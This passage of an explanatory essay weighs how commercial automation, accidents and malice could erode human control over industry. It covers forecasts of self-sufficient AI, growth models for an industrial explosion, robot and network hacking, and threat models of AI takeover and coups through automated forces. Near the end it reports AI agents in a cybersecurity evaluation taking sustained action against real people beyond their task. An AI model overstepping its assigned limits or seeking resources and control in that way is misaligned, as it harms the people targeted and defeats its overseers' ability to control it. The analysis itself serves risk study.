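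Dispersed ownership would guard against control by a small elite, but it would also put more owners in competition with one another, and more of them would have to agree before they could change course. Most people would have lost control of the factories and power plants they depend on whether ownership was dispersed or concentrated, but if only a few owners were in charge, someone could still order the machines to stop.

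### When ownership would stop conferring control

If a pension fund owned the imaginary warehouse and could replace its managers, several things would have to be true before ownership stopped giving it any control.

For the fund to lose control, the AI running the warehouse would have to leave its orders undone, or carrying them out would have to do the fund more harm than it could accept. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, describes boards that try to change direction against their AI systems' advice and see their share prices plummet because the AI had the better strategy. A board in that position can still give the order, but it will probably withdraw it. Withdrawing the order would be a loss of control only if the fund wanted something that it could no longer obtain. If it wanted only higher profits, taking the AI's advice would be sensible.

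Replacing the managers would also have to fail, as it would if the fund could hire only AI systems with the same faults or people who didn't know how to run the warehouse. The fund would get its money back by selling its shares, but the buyer would have the same problem.

Finally, the fund would have to be unable to get help from others. Rival owners could agree to slow down together so that none lost business to the others, or a government could require them all to slow down. Both would have to fail. The owners might not trust one another, and the government might fear falling behind other countries or depend on the same companies for revenue.

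These conditions do not generally hold in late 2026. For example, Alibaba's staff can change the goal of their ordering software and retrain it, and shareholders can still hire human managers who have run a warehouse. The last condition is closest to being met, because companies and governments are already competing hard over AI. The second could be met next without anyone noticing, as experienced managers retire and companies see no reason to train more.

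## Whether an automated industry could sustain itself without people

If people could no longer steer automated companies as owners or voters, they could still stop the companies by refusing to work. A strike by technicians and miners might take months to have much effect, but it would eventually work unless machines could mine, build and repair everything they run on without human labor.

### Self-sufficient AI

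Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a definition of this threshold in January 2026. *Self-sufficient AI* is a population of AI systems, along with its supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

A self-sufficient AI population would first have to keep its existing equipment running. It might run more copies of itself on the same chips for a while by making its software more efficient, but it would eventually need more chips. To make and run them, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and build data centers and power stations. AI systems can't do all this today. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

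Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI systems could operate and repair a power plant, but utilities still employed people to do it. If those people died, there might be too few robots to take over before the power failed. Cotra likes this feature because it makes forecasters say how quickly companies would use the technology. She expects chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate once they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could start doing the work itself.

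No company gains anything from equipment that could keep running after humanity was gone. Commercial automation would therefore make industry self-sufficient only as a by-product of many separate decisions to save on labor, and only if those decisions happened to cover every essential job.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later added three milestones based on what would happen to an industry if its human workers left. At *adequacy*, the machines could still produce something, however little. At *parity*, losing the people would slow the industry less than losing the AI systems would. At *supremacy*, output would rise because people had only been slowing production. Cotra argues that no major industry has reached even adequacy. A farm with tractors and combine harvesters would produce nothing without people, even though losing the machines would cut its harvest by well over 90 percent.

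She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and that AI production, which includes chip plants and power stations, will take longer. Even adequate production would not be self-sufficient if the machines made fewer chips than wore out.

### Hands, brains and repairs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra defended her forecast against Timothy B. Lee, who writes the technology newsletter Understanding AI. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that such AI never arrives.

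Cotra and Lee disagree first about whether today's humanoid robots need better software or better hardware. Cotra suspects that software is the main problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the hands are also far behind. A robot has to use exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it, and a human hand has 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025).

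Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the robot maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids won't develop skilled hands despite the large sums companies are spending to train them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarized part of his argument by saying that engineers lack sensors that could record the touch signals people rely on, so they have no suitable data to train robots on. She added that others expect different kinds of sensors to compensate, much as radar and laser sensors supplement cameras in self-driving cars.

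Robots can already do some delicate work without humanlike touch. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes robot arms from Flexiv that use cameras and force sensors to plug memory cards into running servers. A factory in Shanghai uses the company's system for installing memory cards. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This supports Cotra, because those amputees do the work with human brains and far worse hands than many robots have.

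Humanoids are still slow, however. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They needed about 15,000 training grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. The article estimates that humanoids will need at least eight more years, until 2034 at the earliest, before they can do jobs such as welding, painting and wiring in car plants. That would leave little time for them to learn to run mines and power lines by Cotra's ten-year mark. Software is also a problem. Elon Musk acknowledges that Tesla's Optimus struggles to complete varied tasks independently, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*.

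Lee's other worry about bodies is how long they last. A person can work for decades, while a robot might go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The effect on numbers is large:

*robots in service = robots built per year × working life in years*

A company that built a million robots a year would have about 19,000 in service if each lasted a week, and 5 million if each lasted five years. Repairs would make them last longer, but in a self-sufficient industry other robots would have to do the repairs.

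Once a robot with humanlike abilities exists, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones into use. His caution comes partly from Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. Six years ago they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, even though he thinks the company needed no major breakthrough. Cotra asked whether it would be fair to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. From about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, yearly doubling would bring cumulative production past 100 million in 2036 and past a billion in 2040. Production numbers alone therefore don't rule out her forecast, but Lee would start counting only once the robots were good enough.

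### Knowledge and scattered jobs

Chip plants depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a specific problem on a particular machine.

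Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. She adds that the systems might be intelligent enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though badly at first.

Lee questioned whether automating a chip plant would be profitable, since replacing the workers would save their salaries but might not make the plant produce chips any faster. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips is outrunning supply, so the profit would come from building more plants, and Collier noted that the United States lacks trained people to staff them. This gives companies a good reason to record what their experts know. They have less reason to record how to restart a plant after everything has stopped, since that almost never happens, but a self-sufficient industry might need that knowledge after a single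 long power failure.

The hardest jobs to automate may be simple ones in awkward places. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A machine might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there for the other 1 percent. He expects companies to keep pairing specialized machines with people, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and it can do the job if a person sets a box of parts beside it.

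The payback calculation supports Lee here. A robot never pays for itself if it replaces too little human work, and a mine might need a person for just two hours a week. Companies cutting costs could therefore automate nearly everything and still leave industry just short of self-sufficiency. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to close the gap by learning many jobs, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. A mine might buy one robot to do twenty rare jobs, even though no single job would justify buying it.

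An automated industry might also be able to sustain itself without large robots. Cotra thinks very intelligent AI systems could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades.

### How many people would remain

Cotra also considers a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work under an AI system's direction. She asked Lee whether a thousand of them might be enough. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people would tolerate it, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the leftover jobs. Lee doubted that too, because those jobs are spread across the world.

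The number of people the machines depend on affects who could stop them. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. A strike by all of them would be very hard to organize, but their employers couldn't easily replace them. If only a thousand people were essential, a handful might be able to halt the whole system, and their employers could afford to pay them almost anything not to. Everyone else could no longer stop the machines by striking, even though the machines still needed some people. Cotra worries that at this stage an AI system could get by with a small group of coerced or willing helpers. She also thinks AI systems might be able to take and keep control while they still depended on people for important physical work, so the danger could begin before they were self-sufficient.

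Nobody has counted these workers carefully. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole production chain, starting with how much of the work machines already do at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. She would also like them to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. She expects a period when robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether anyone could replace the few people left.

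Lee would watch humanoids in particular. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential. Rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even ones with mediocre hands, would suggest that he was wrong. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, but few of the robots seem to do factory work, so this is weak evidence against him.

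### Growth when machines build machines

A self-sufficient industry that only replaced its worn-out parts could remain a small share of the economy, so its importance would depend on how quickly it could grow. Robots already help make robots on a tiny scale. At a factory that the parts maker Schaeffler opened in China in October 2026, six humanoids work on a line that assembles robot joints (Monika, 2026, *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training*).

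If machines could do all such work, production might expand in an *industrial explosion*, rapid compounding growth in which machines build the machines that replace workers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its own output. An economy with a single product, which serves as both material and equipment, is enough to show the idea:

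1 = *a* + *dk* + *gk*

The 1 on the left is a year's output. A fraction *a* of it is used up in production, as steel and electricity are in a real factory. The stock of equipment, *k*, is measured in years of output. A share *d* of the stock wears out each year, so *dk* goes to replacements. The rest of the output can expand the stock at the rate *g*.

If *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1, materials take half the output and replacements take another 6 percent. The remaining 44 percent becomes new equipment, so *g* = 0.44 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.73 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ *g*, or about 11 months.

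Wages don't appear in the equation because machines do all the work. If people instead consumed 42 of the remaining 44 percent, the economy would grow by about 3 percent a year, about as fast as real economies do. Investing more in today's economy wouldn't produce explosive growth, because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

The same equation gives a rough test of self-sufficiency. If people vanished and the machines could run the existing equipment at just 12 percent of its normal output, they would still make enough to replace what wore out. But the equation assumes an economy with only one product, so it leaves out the possibility of running out of a single essential part. In a real economy, machines that ran most factories perfectly would still fail if they couldn't keep the chip plants going.

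### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder applied von Neumann's method to US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated the highest rate at which all the industries could grow together while each still got the supplies it needed. He found that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output about once a year.

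His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), assumes the same $30,000 robot as his payback example. It also assumes that data centers take over all of workers' thinking, with one server replacing about 130 people. Each server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment. The figure of 130 is very uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

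The results change as the series adds more realistic conditions:

| Conditions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor, factories as busy as today | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories also run at emergency levels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining also needs twice the equipment, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
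| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

In this model, growth depends much less on the resources needed to replace workers than on how much equipment each industry needs and how many hours a week that equipment runs. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times the computing power, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories as busy as they are today.

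Construction delays have a larger effect because unfinished factories tie up materials without producing anything. In the one-product economy, a six-month wait before new equipment starts work would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 15, and a two-year wait would lengthen it to about 25. The table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. That requires very fast construction, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

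Consumption slows growth but doesn't stop it. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods available to people. He thinks competition would push companies and countries to reinvest more than half.

These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so the first doubling would be slower. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the output of electricity and other utilities to measure the economy's size, and estimates that this output would double in about four years, then again in about two more. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during this boom than before it, because investors would be competing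 for every available worker. Those workers could have more bargaining power than ever for a few years.

Production could later speed up further even without new inventions. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months if companies redesigned production for machines. They could leave out offices and drivers' cabs, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. These changes would also make the sites harder for people to run again.

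The weak point of Binder's analysis is that it assumes full automation, and he acknowledges that forecasts of ordinary growth may be right if that never comes. Vasco Grilo made a similar criticism when he reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). He thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The analysis therefore can't help decide between Cotra and Lee.

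### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call a rough research note, describes how industry might come to run without people. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might carry a phone whose camera and microphone let software monitor the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double workers' productivity and that better-run companies could triple output. Another doubling could come from office workers switching to manual jobs, for a total gain of about tenfold. People would still do the physical work, so they could still strike, but they would have handed most of the decisions to AI.

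In the second stage, robots take over the physical work and factories build more robot factories. The number of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that in this stage it would at first double in about a year, though their appendix ends with a vaguer estimate of a few years.

One of their methods starts from the equipment and buildings of American manufacturing, which are worth about twice the value the sector adds each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because robots could work at night and AI could manage factories better. The other method asks how soon a $100,000 robot could pay for a copy of itself. Their simple answer is five months, but they raise it to between one and two years, before allowing for cheaper labor, because new robots would also need new factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*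 (2025) also estimates that a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months. It adds that the number of robots could grow faster than their earnings alone would allow, because outside investors would pay for more.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate agrees well with Binder's, but the two estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both analyses assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies.

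They differ more about later growth. Binder's main estimate holds technology fixed, while Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become easier to make as production grows. They guess that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. In their third stage, machines built at a very small scale might double in days or weeks. They base this on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. Animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a machine that copies itself that way, so this stage is much more speculative than the first two.

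### Energy, diminishing returns and slow adoption

Binder doesn't think raw materials would prevent rapid growth, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy very much. Copper ore is getting poorer, but aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the oil that remains. If people also chose not to burn coal and gas, the economy would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and would take closer to two years than one to double.

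More generally, growth might slow because doubling the machines may not fully double the output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that models of explosive growth, including one by Davidson, depend on the "knife edge" assumption that it does. If output rises even slightly less with each doubling of machines, growth eventually slows.

This is true eventually, but that could be a long way off. If output were proportional to the number of machines raised to the power 0.95 instead of 1, the doubling time of the one-product economy would rise from 11 months to about 17 after ten doublings of the machines. With a power of 0.8, it would rise to more than six years. The result depends on how strongly returns diminish. Binder has some reason to expect a mild effect, since companies can copy factories and only things like land and ore are truly limited.

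Binder treats slow adoption as a delay. He argues that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few extra years for companies to adopt it would make little difference. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but a few extra years could matter a great deal to people who want to keep enough skills and tools to run things by hand. Binder also expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it, because companies could build elsewhere.

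### Jobs that machines still could not do

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe production as a chain with "weak links". Every task in their model is essential, so output is limited by the other tasks even if some can be done in infinite amounts. For example, unlimited robot welders can't produce more cars than the supply of chips allows.

Binder replies that people whose jobs are automated could do the jobs that remain. If only one task in 20 still needed people, everyone could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. But a laid-off accountant can't repair chip-making equipment without training, and the scattered jobs Lee describes might be thousands of miles from the people looking for work. If the remaining tasks needed rare skills, production could run short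 of workers long before it grew 20-fold.

Chip production is the most likely place for a hidden bottleneck. A commenter on Binder's series thought it might well be the main bottleneck, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He also said he hadn't studied the industry in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger category. Purchase records can show how much a chip plant spends on machinery but not how much it depends on a few experienced engineers.

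Physical work could also take much longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example of an economy with one cognitive task and one physical task. Growing computing power automates the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. Between those points, workers still receive about half of all income. The 80-year gap is an illustration, not a forecast, because it follows from the paper's assumption about how much more computing the physical task needs. If a similar gap did occur, people would keep their bargaining power for generations after AI had taken over office work.

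Binder's reply about the last tasks also implies that an industrial explosion could begin before machines were self-sufficient. An economy 20 times the size of today's could still stop if the people doing one task in 20 stopped working. But by then, those people would probably depend on that economy for food and heat.

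## How the commercial route differs from accident and from malice

Commercial automation could leave people dependent on machines they can't direct, even if no machine fails and nobody wishes them harm. A serious accident or an attack could do the same, but people would probably notice within days, and they would usually have something to repair or someone to stop.

| | Accident | Malice | Commerce |
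| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts it | A fault, an error or an unforeseen interaction | A hostile act by people or by an AI system | A purchase or staffing cut that saves money |
| Whether anyone intends the loss | No | Yes | Usually not, although managers intend each step |
| Warning signs | Near misses, alarms, smaller failures of the same kind | Intrusions or odd orders, which the attacker tries to hide | Fewer trained workers, thinner stocks and disused manual controls, alongside good profits |
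| Speed | Seconds to days | Months of hidden preparation, then hours or days | Years to decades |
| Spread | Through connections and shared parts | Wherever the attacker has access | Through competition, even between companies with no connection |
| Reversibility | Usually days to months, if equipment and skills survive | Harder, because the attacker may resist the repair | Harder every year, as workers leave and buildings change |
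| Who is liable | The operator or manufacturer, if careless or if the product was defective | The attacker, and sometimes a careless operator or developer | Usually nobody |
| Remedy that fits | Investigation, repair and spare capacity | Security, policing, divided authority and better-aligned AI | Rules or agreements that cover all competitors, and payment for human fallback |

Which precautions work depends on how the loss of control spreads. Isolating a warehouse's computers from other companies' systems protects it from their faults and makes it harder to attack. Isolation doesn't reduce competitive pressure, because a company whose warehouse has its own software and power supply will still lay off its pickers if rivals' prices force it to.

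Chin also describes gradual loss of control as spread over many actors but, less convincingly, classifies it as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mostly with those involved in causing it. Customers of the imaginary warehouse are involved only as buyers. They have no say in whether it keeps a reserve crew, and they would suffer most of the harm from a stoppage.

Negligence law deals with accidents much better than with the harm caused by commercial automation. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her loss by doing so. She can do this if a company's robot burns down her shop. But if a hundred warehouses have stopped employing pickers and a town can no longer manage without the software, each owner can truthfully say that keeping his own pickers would have made no difference. Even after an accident,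 much of the cost goes unpaid, because English and American courts seldom compensate people for purely financial losses if they had no contract with the careless company.

### A warehouse fire and a street full of stalled cars

Ocado, a British online supermarket, runs automated warehouses where robots drive across a grid above the stacked goods. On July 16, 2021, three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, southeast London, and started a fire. About 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters came, but nobody reported injuries, according to Euronews (2021).

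The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse damaged less than 1 percent of the grid. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that part of the site was working again two days later and that other Ocado warehouses took over customers' orders. Full recovery took longer, and CIR Magazine's *Ocado counts the cost of warehouse fire* reports that revenue fell 19 percent in the seven weeks after the fire. Davey (2021) puts the lost revenue at about £35 million ($48.5 million).

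An earlier fire, in 2019, did far more damage. An electrical fault in a battery set a robot alight at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, and the company had to rebuild the whole site, according to Reuters. The Independent's *Ocado slumps to £215m losses after fire destroys robot warehouse* puts the cost at £94.1 million. Ocado reviewed its fire safety afterward, and it credits measures from that review with containing the fire at Erith. The company is judging its own work, and the two fires were not identical, but the difference in damage is large enough to suggest that the review helped.

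The second accident happened on the public streets of San Francisco. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the middle of the street.

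*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed too. Some stalled taxis blocked others, and a commentary at Stanford CIS, a law school research center, notes that staff might have had to free certain cars first, which is hard when the system treats each car as independent. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next afternoon, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025). The city recovered from the stalled cars within about a day, but Axios warns that hundreds of stalled taxis would be much more dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire.

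Like the lone operator with a thousand robots to restart, Waymo's staff could handle ordinary exceptions but were too few to handle a whole fleet's at once. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means asking people less often. That is a sensible fix if most of the checks were unnecessary, but it also moves another decision from people to software. Waymo therefore responded to an accident by going further along the commercial route.

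### Normal accidents

The streets could jam without any single part of Waymo's system breaking. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and coolant escaped. An indicator in the control room depended on the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so it suggested that the valve had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was small, and the operators' response made sense given what they could see.

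Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents likely. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a system with *tight coupling*, there is little time or slack between a failure and its effects. An assembly line is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so when a machine stops, the line halts and everyone understands why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can last for months without harming the others. Perrow thought serious accidents were "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

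Safety equipment may not solve the problem, because every added alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Training has limits too. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when it surprises them, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and favors drilled responses under central command. Perrow doubted that an organization could both give operators that freedom and run on central command well.

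Other researchers thought he was too pessimistic. They found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control, though complex and tightly coupled, had operated for years with very few serious accidents, partly because they employed many experienced people who practiced constantly and could depart from routine when something looked wrong. Spending on such staff and their practice is among the first things a company cuts when it automates.

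Companies also couple their systems more tightly when they cut slack to save money. If a shop keeps three days of food on its shelves, a stalled warehouse has three days to recover before the shop runs out. If better ordering software cuts the stock to one day's worth, a two-day fault that shoppers would not have noticed before now empties the shelves, even though the warehouse is no less reliable. Running a data center's coolant warmer or keeping no spare truck drivers has a similar effect.

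### Why working systems escape investigation

The fire at Erith was a distinct event with a known date, place and cost, and it involved three damaged robots. Firefighters, journalists and shareholders wanted to know what had happened, and Ocado had a strong financial reason to prevent another fire. Accident investigators usually look for the point where events departed from the plan, and once they find it they often know what to repair.

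When the operator of the imaginary warehouse lays off the last picker, everything goes to plan. The operator saves money, customers get their parcels, and there is no broken part to examine. An auditor could discover that nobody can run the warehouse by hand any more, but only if someone had asked her to check.

A whole region can lose its pickers just as quietly. If 10 percent of the warehouses that still have pickers drop them each year, half will have done so before the end of the seventh year. The number of warehouses dropping their pickers falls each year because fewer have any left, so a regulator who watched only that number would conclude that the trend was fading.

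Working products sometimes attract investigation. Chin describes refrigerators that worked well but used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and it took effect in 1989. Chin offers this as a precedent for environmental harm from AI, but it also resembles the commercial route in that nobody intended the damage, nothing malfunctioned, and one manufacturer acting alone could not have prevented it.

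Scientists could measure ozone, and manufacturers could find other gases to use. But governments don't routinely measure how much of the work in a region's warehouses or power plants people could do by hand, so a comparable warning about people's ability to take over would be difficult to confirm.

### Outsiders who take over machines

Malice covers several kinds of actor, and the public evidence is best for outsiders who break into someone else's machines. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new foreign-made models of mobile robots from the American market because a White House task force had found that they could endanger critical infrastructure, according to Ford (2026), *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*.

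The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the published research behind that finding. One researcher could access the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000 according to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Others gained full control of several Unitree models, including humanoids, through a weakness that could let an attack spread to nearby robots. In August 2026 another researcher disclosed two more ways to take full control of a Unitree humanoid, and SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported that nobody had publicly verified a fix at that time.

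These are demonstrations by researchers. The survey *SoK* (2025) organized 39 documented attacks and 35 defenses that apply to the technology in humanoids, but found no major public attack on humanoids themselves as of August 2025. There are still too few humanoids for a country's factories or freight to depend on them, so an attacker who took some over would gain little physical control. The same weakness would be much more serious in robots that loaded a country's trucks.

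The FCC's rule addresses only part of the danger. Stores can still sell previously approved models, and stationary factory robots are exempt. The rule is also based on where a robot is made, so an American-made robot with the same weakness could be sold. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the ban was also meant to secure supply chains, which helps explain why it depends more on a robot's origin than on its security.

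The FCC also barred new foreign-made networked inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Forescout found 46 flaws in products from three makers. The researchers described how someone who controlled many inverters at once might destabilize a grid, but had not seen this happen.

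Attackers could also reach machines through a company's ordinary computers. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building and securing. Two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run that finished, 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A successful run with the newer model typically cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model never succeeded.

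The AI Security Institute had not deliberately planted a way into the simulated network, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). But it had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or get past a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that attackers using AI had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.

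Zero Energy was an office network, so breaking into it didn't require control of any machinery. In a separate test that came closer to physical equipment, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Defenders can use the same abilities. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so they could look for weaknesses before an attacker did.

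An intruder may be able to halt operations without reaching the machinery. NotPetya disabled Maersk's office computers, and some container terminals closed for days even though their cranes were undamaged. Haigh advises companies to be able to isolate an infected system while keeping critical services running. This is much easier when people can take over the work, so a company that dismisses its pickers and drivers to save money also weakens its defense.

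### Seizing power without soldiers or strikers

People inside a government or company may already have the authority to send orders to the machines, or the keys to change their software, so they don't need to break in. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human misuse can begin with a system that works as intended, and a seizure of power through automated forces would be an extreme case of such misuse.

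A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey the plotters or at least stand aside, and workers have to keep the country running. In March 1920, troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of the German government. The elected government's supporters called a general strike, which stopped trains and cut off water, gas and electricity to much of the city. Senior officials also refused to follow Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

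In Chile in 1973, enough of the armed forces did cooperate for a coup to succeed. Chin points out that President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent in an election six months earlier, but Allende could do little once the military turned against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. Chin treats the coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by an AI system, though it is a more direct precedent for a takeover by people who use automated forces.

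Someone plotting to seize power would need to persuade fewer people if drones and robots replaced soldiers. A general strike might not stop the trains or cut off a city's electricity if power stations, ports and freight were automated. Companies that automated these services to save on wages would have removed one of the population's defenses against such a plot, without intending to help anyone take power.

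Automation would not remove every obstacle. Mechanics could refuse to service the drones and suppliers could refuse to deliver fuel, unless robots had taken over those jobs too. Engineers could also design weapons to require approval from several people in different institutions. But a strike would slow an automated system only as it ran short of repairs and supplies, which could take longer than the four days Kapp's opponents needed to defeat him.

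The malice route could produce a small elite like the one Davidson thinks might come to dominate if markets are simply left to run. The routes differ in how the elite gains power. Owners who accumulate factories lawfully are on the commercial route, but they switch to the malice route if they order those factories' robots to occupy parliament.

### When an AI system acts against its operators

Sienicki and Sienicki explain why a misaligned AI system might try to take control of machines. Resources, freedom of action and continued operation can be useful for many different tasks, so a system might seek them even if its developers gave it no such goal, although not every capable system necessarily will.

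There is some evidence of AI systems going beyond their instructions. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest tests, restricted that access, began monitoring runs in real time, and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them.

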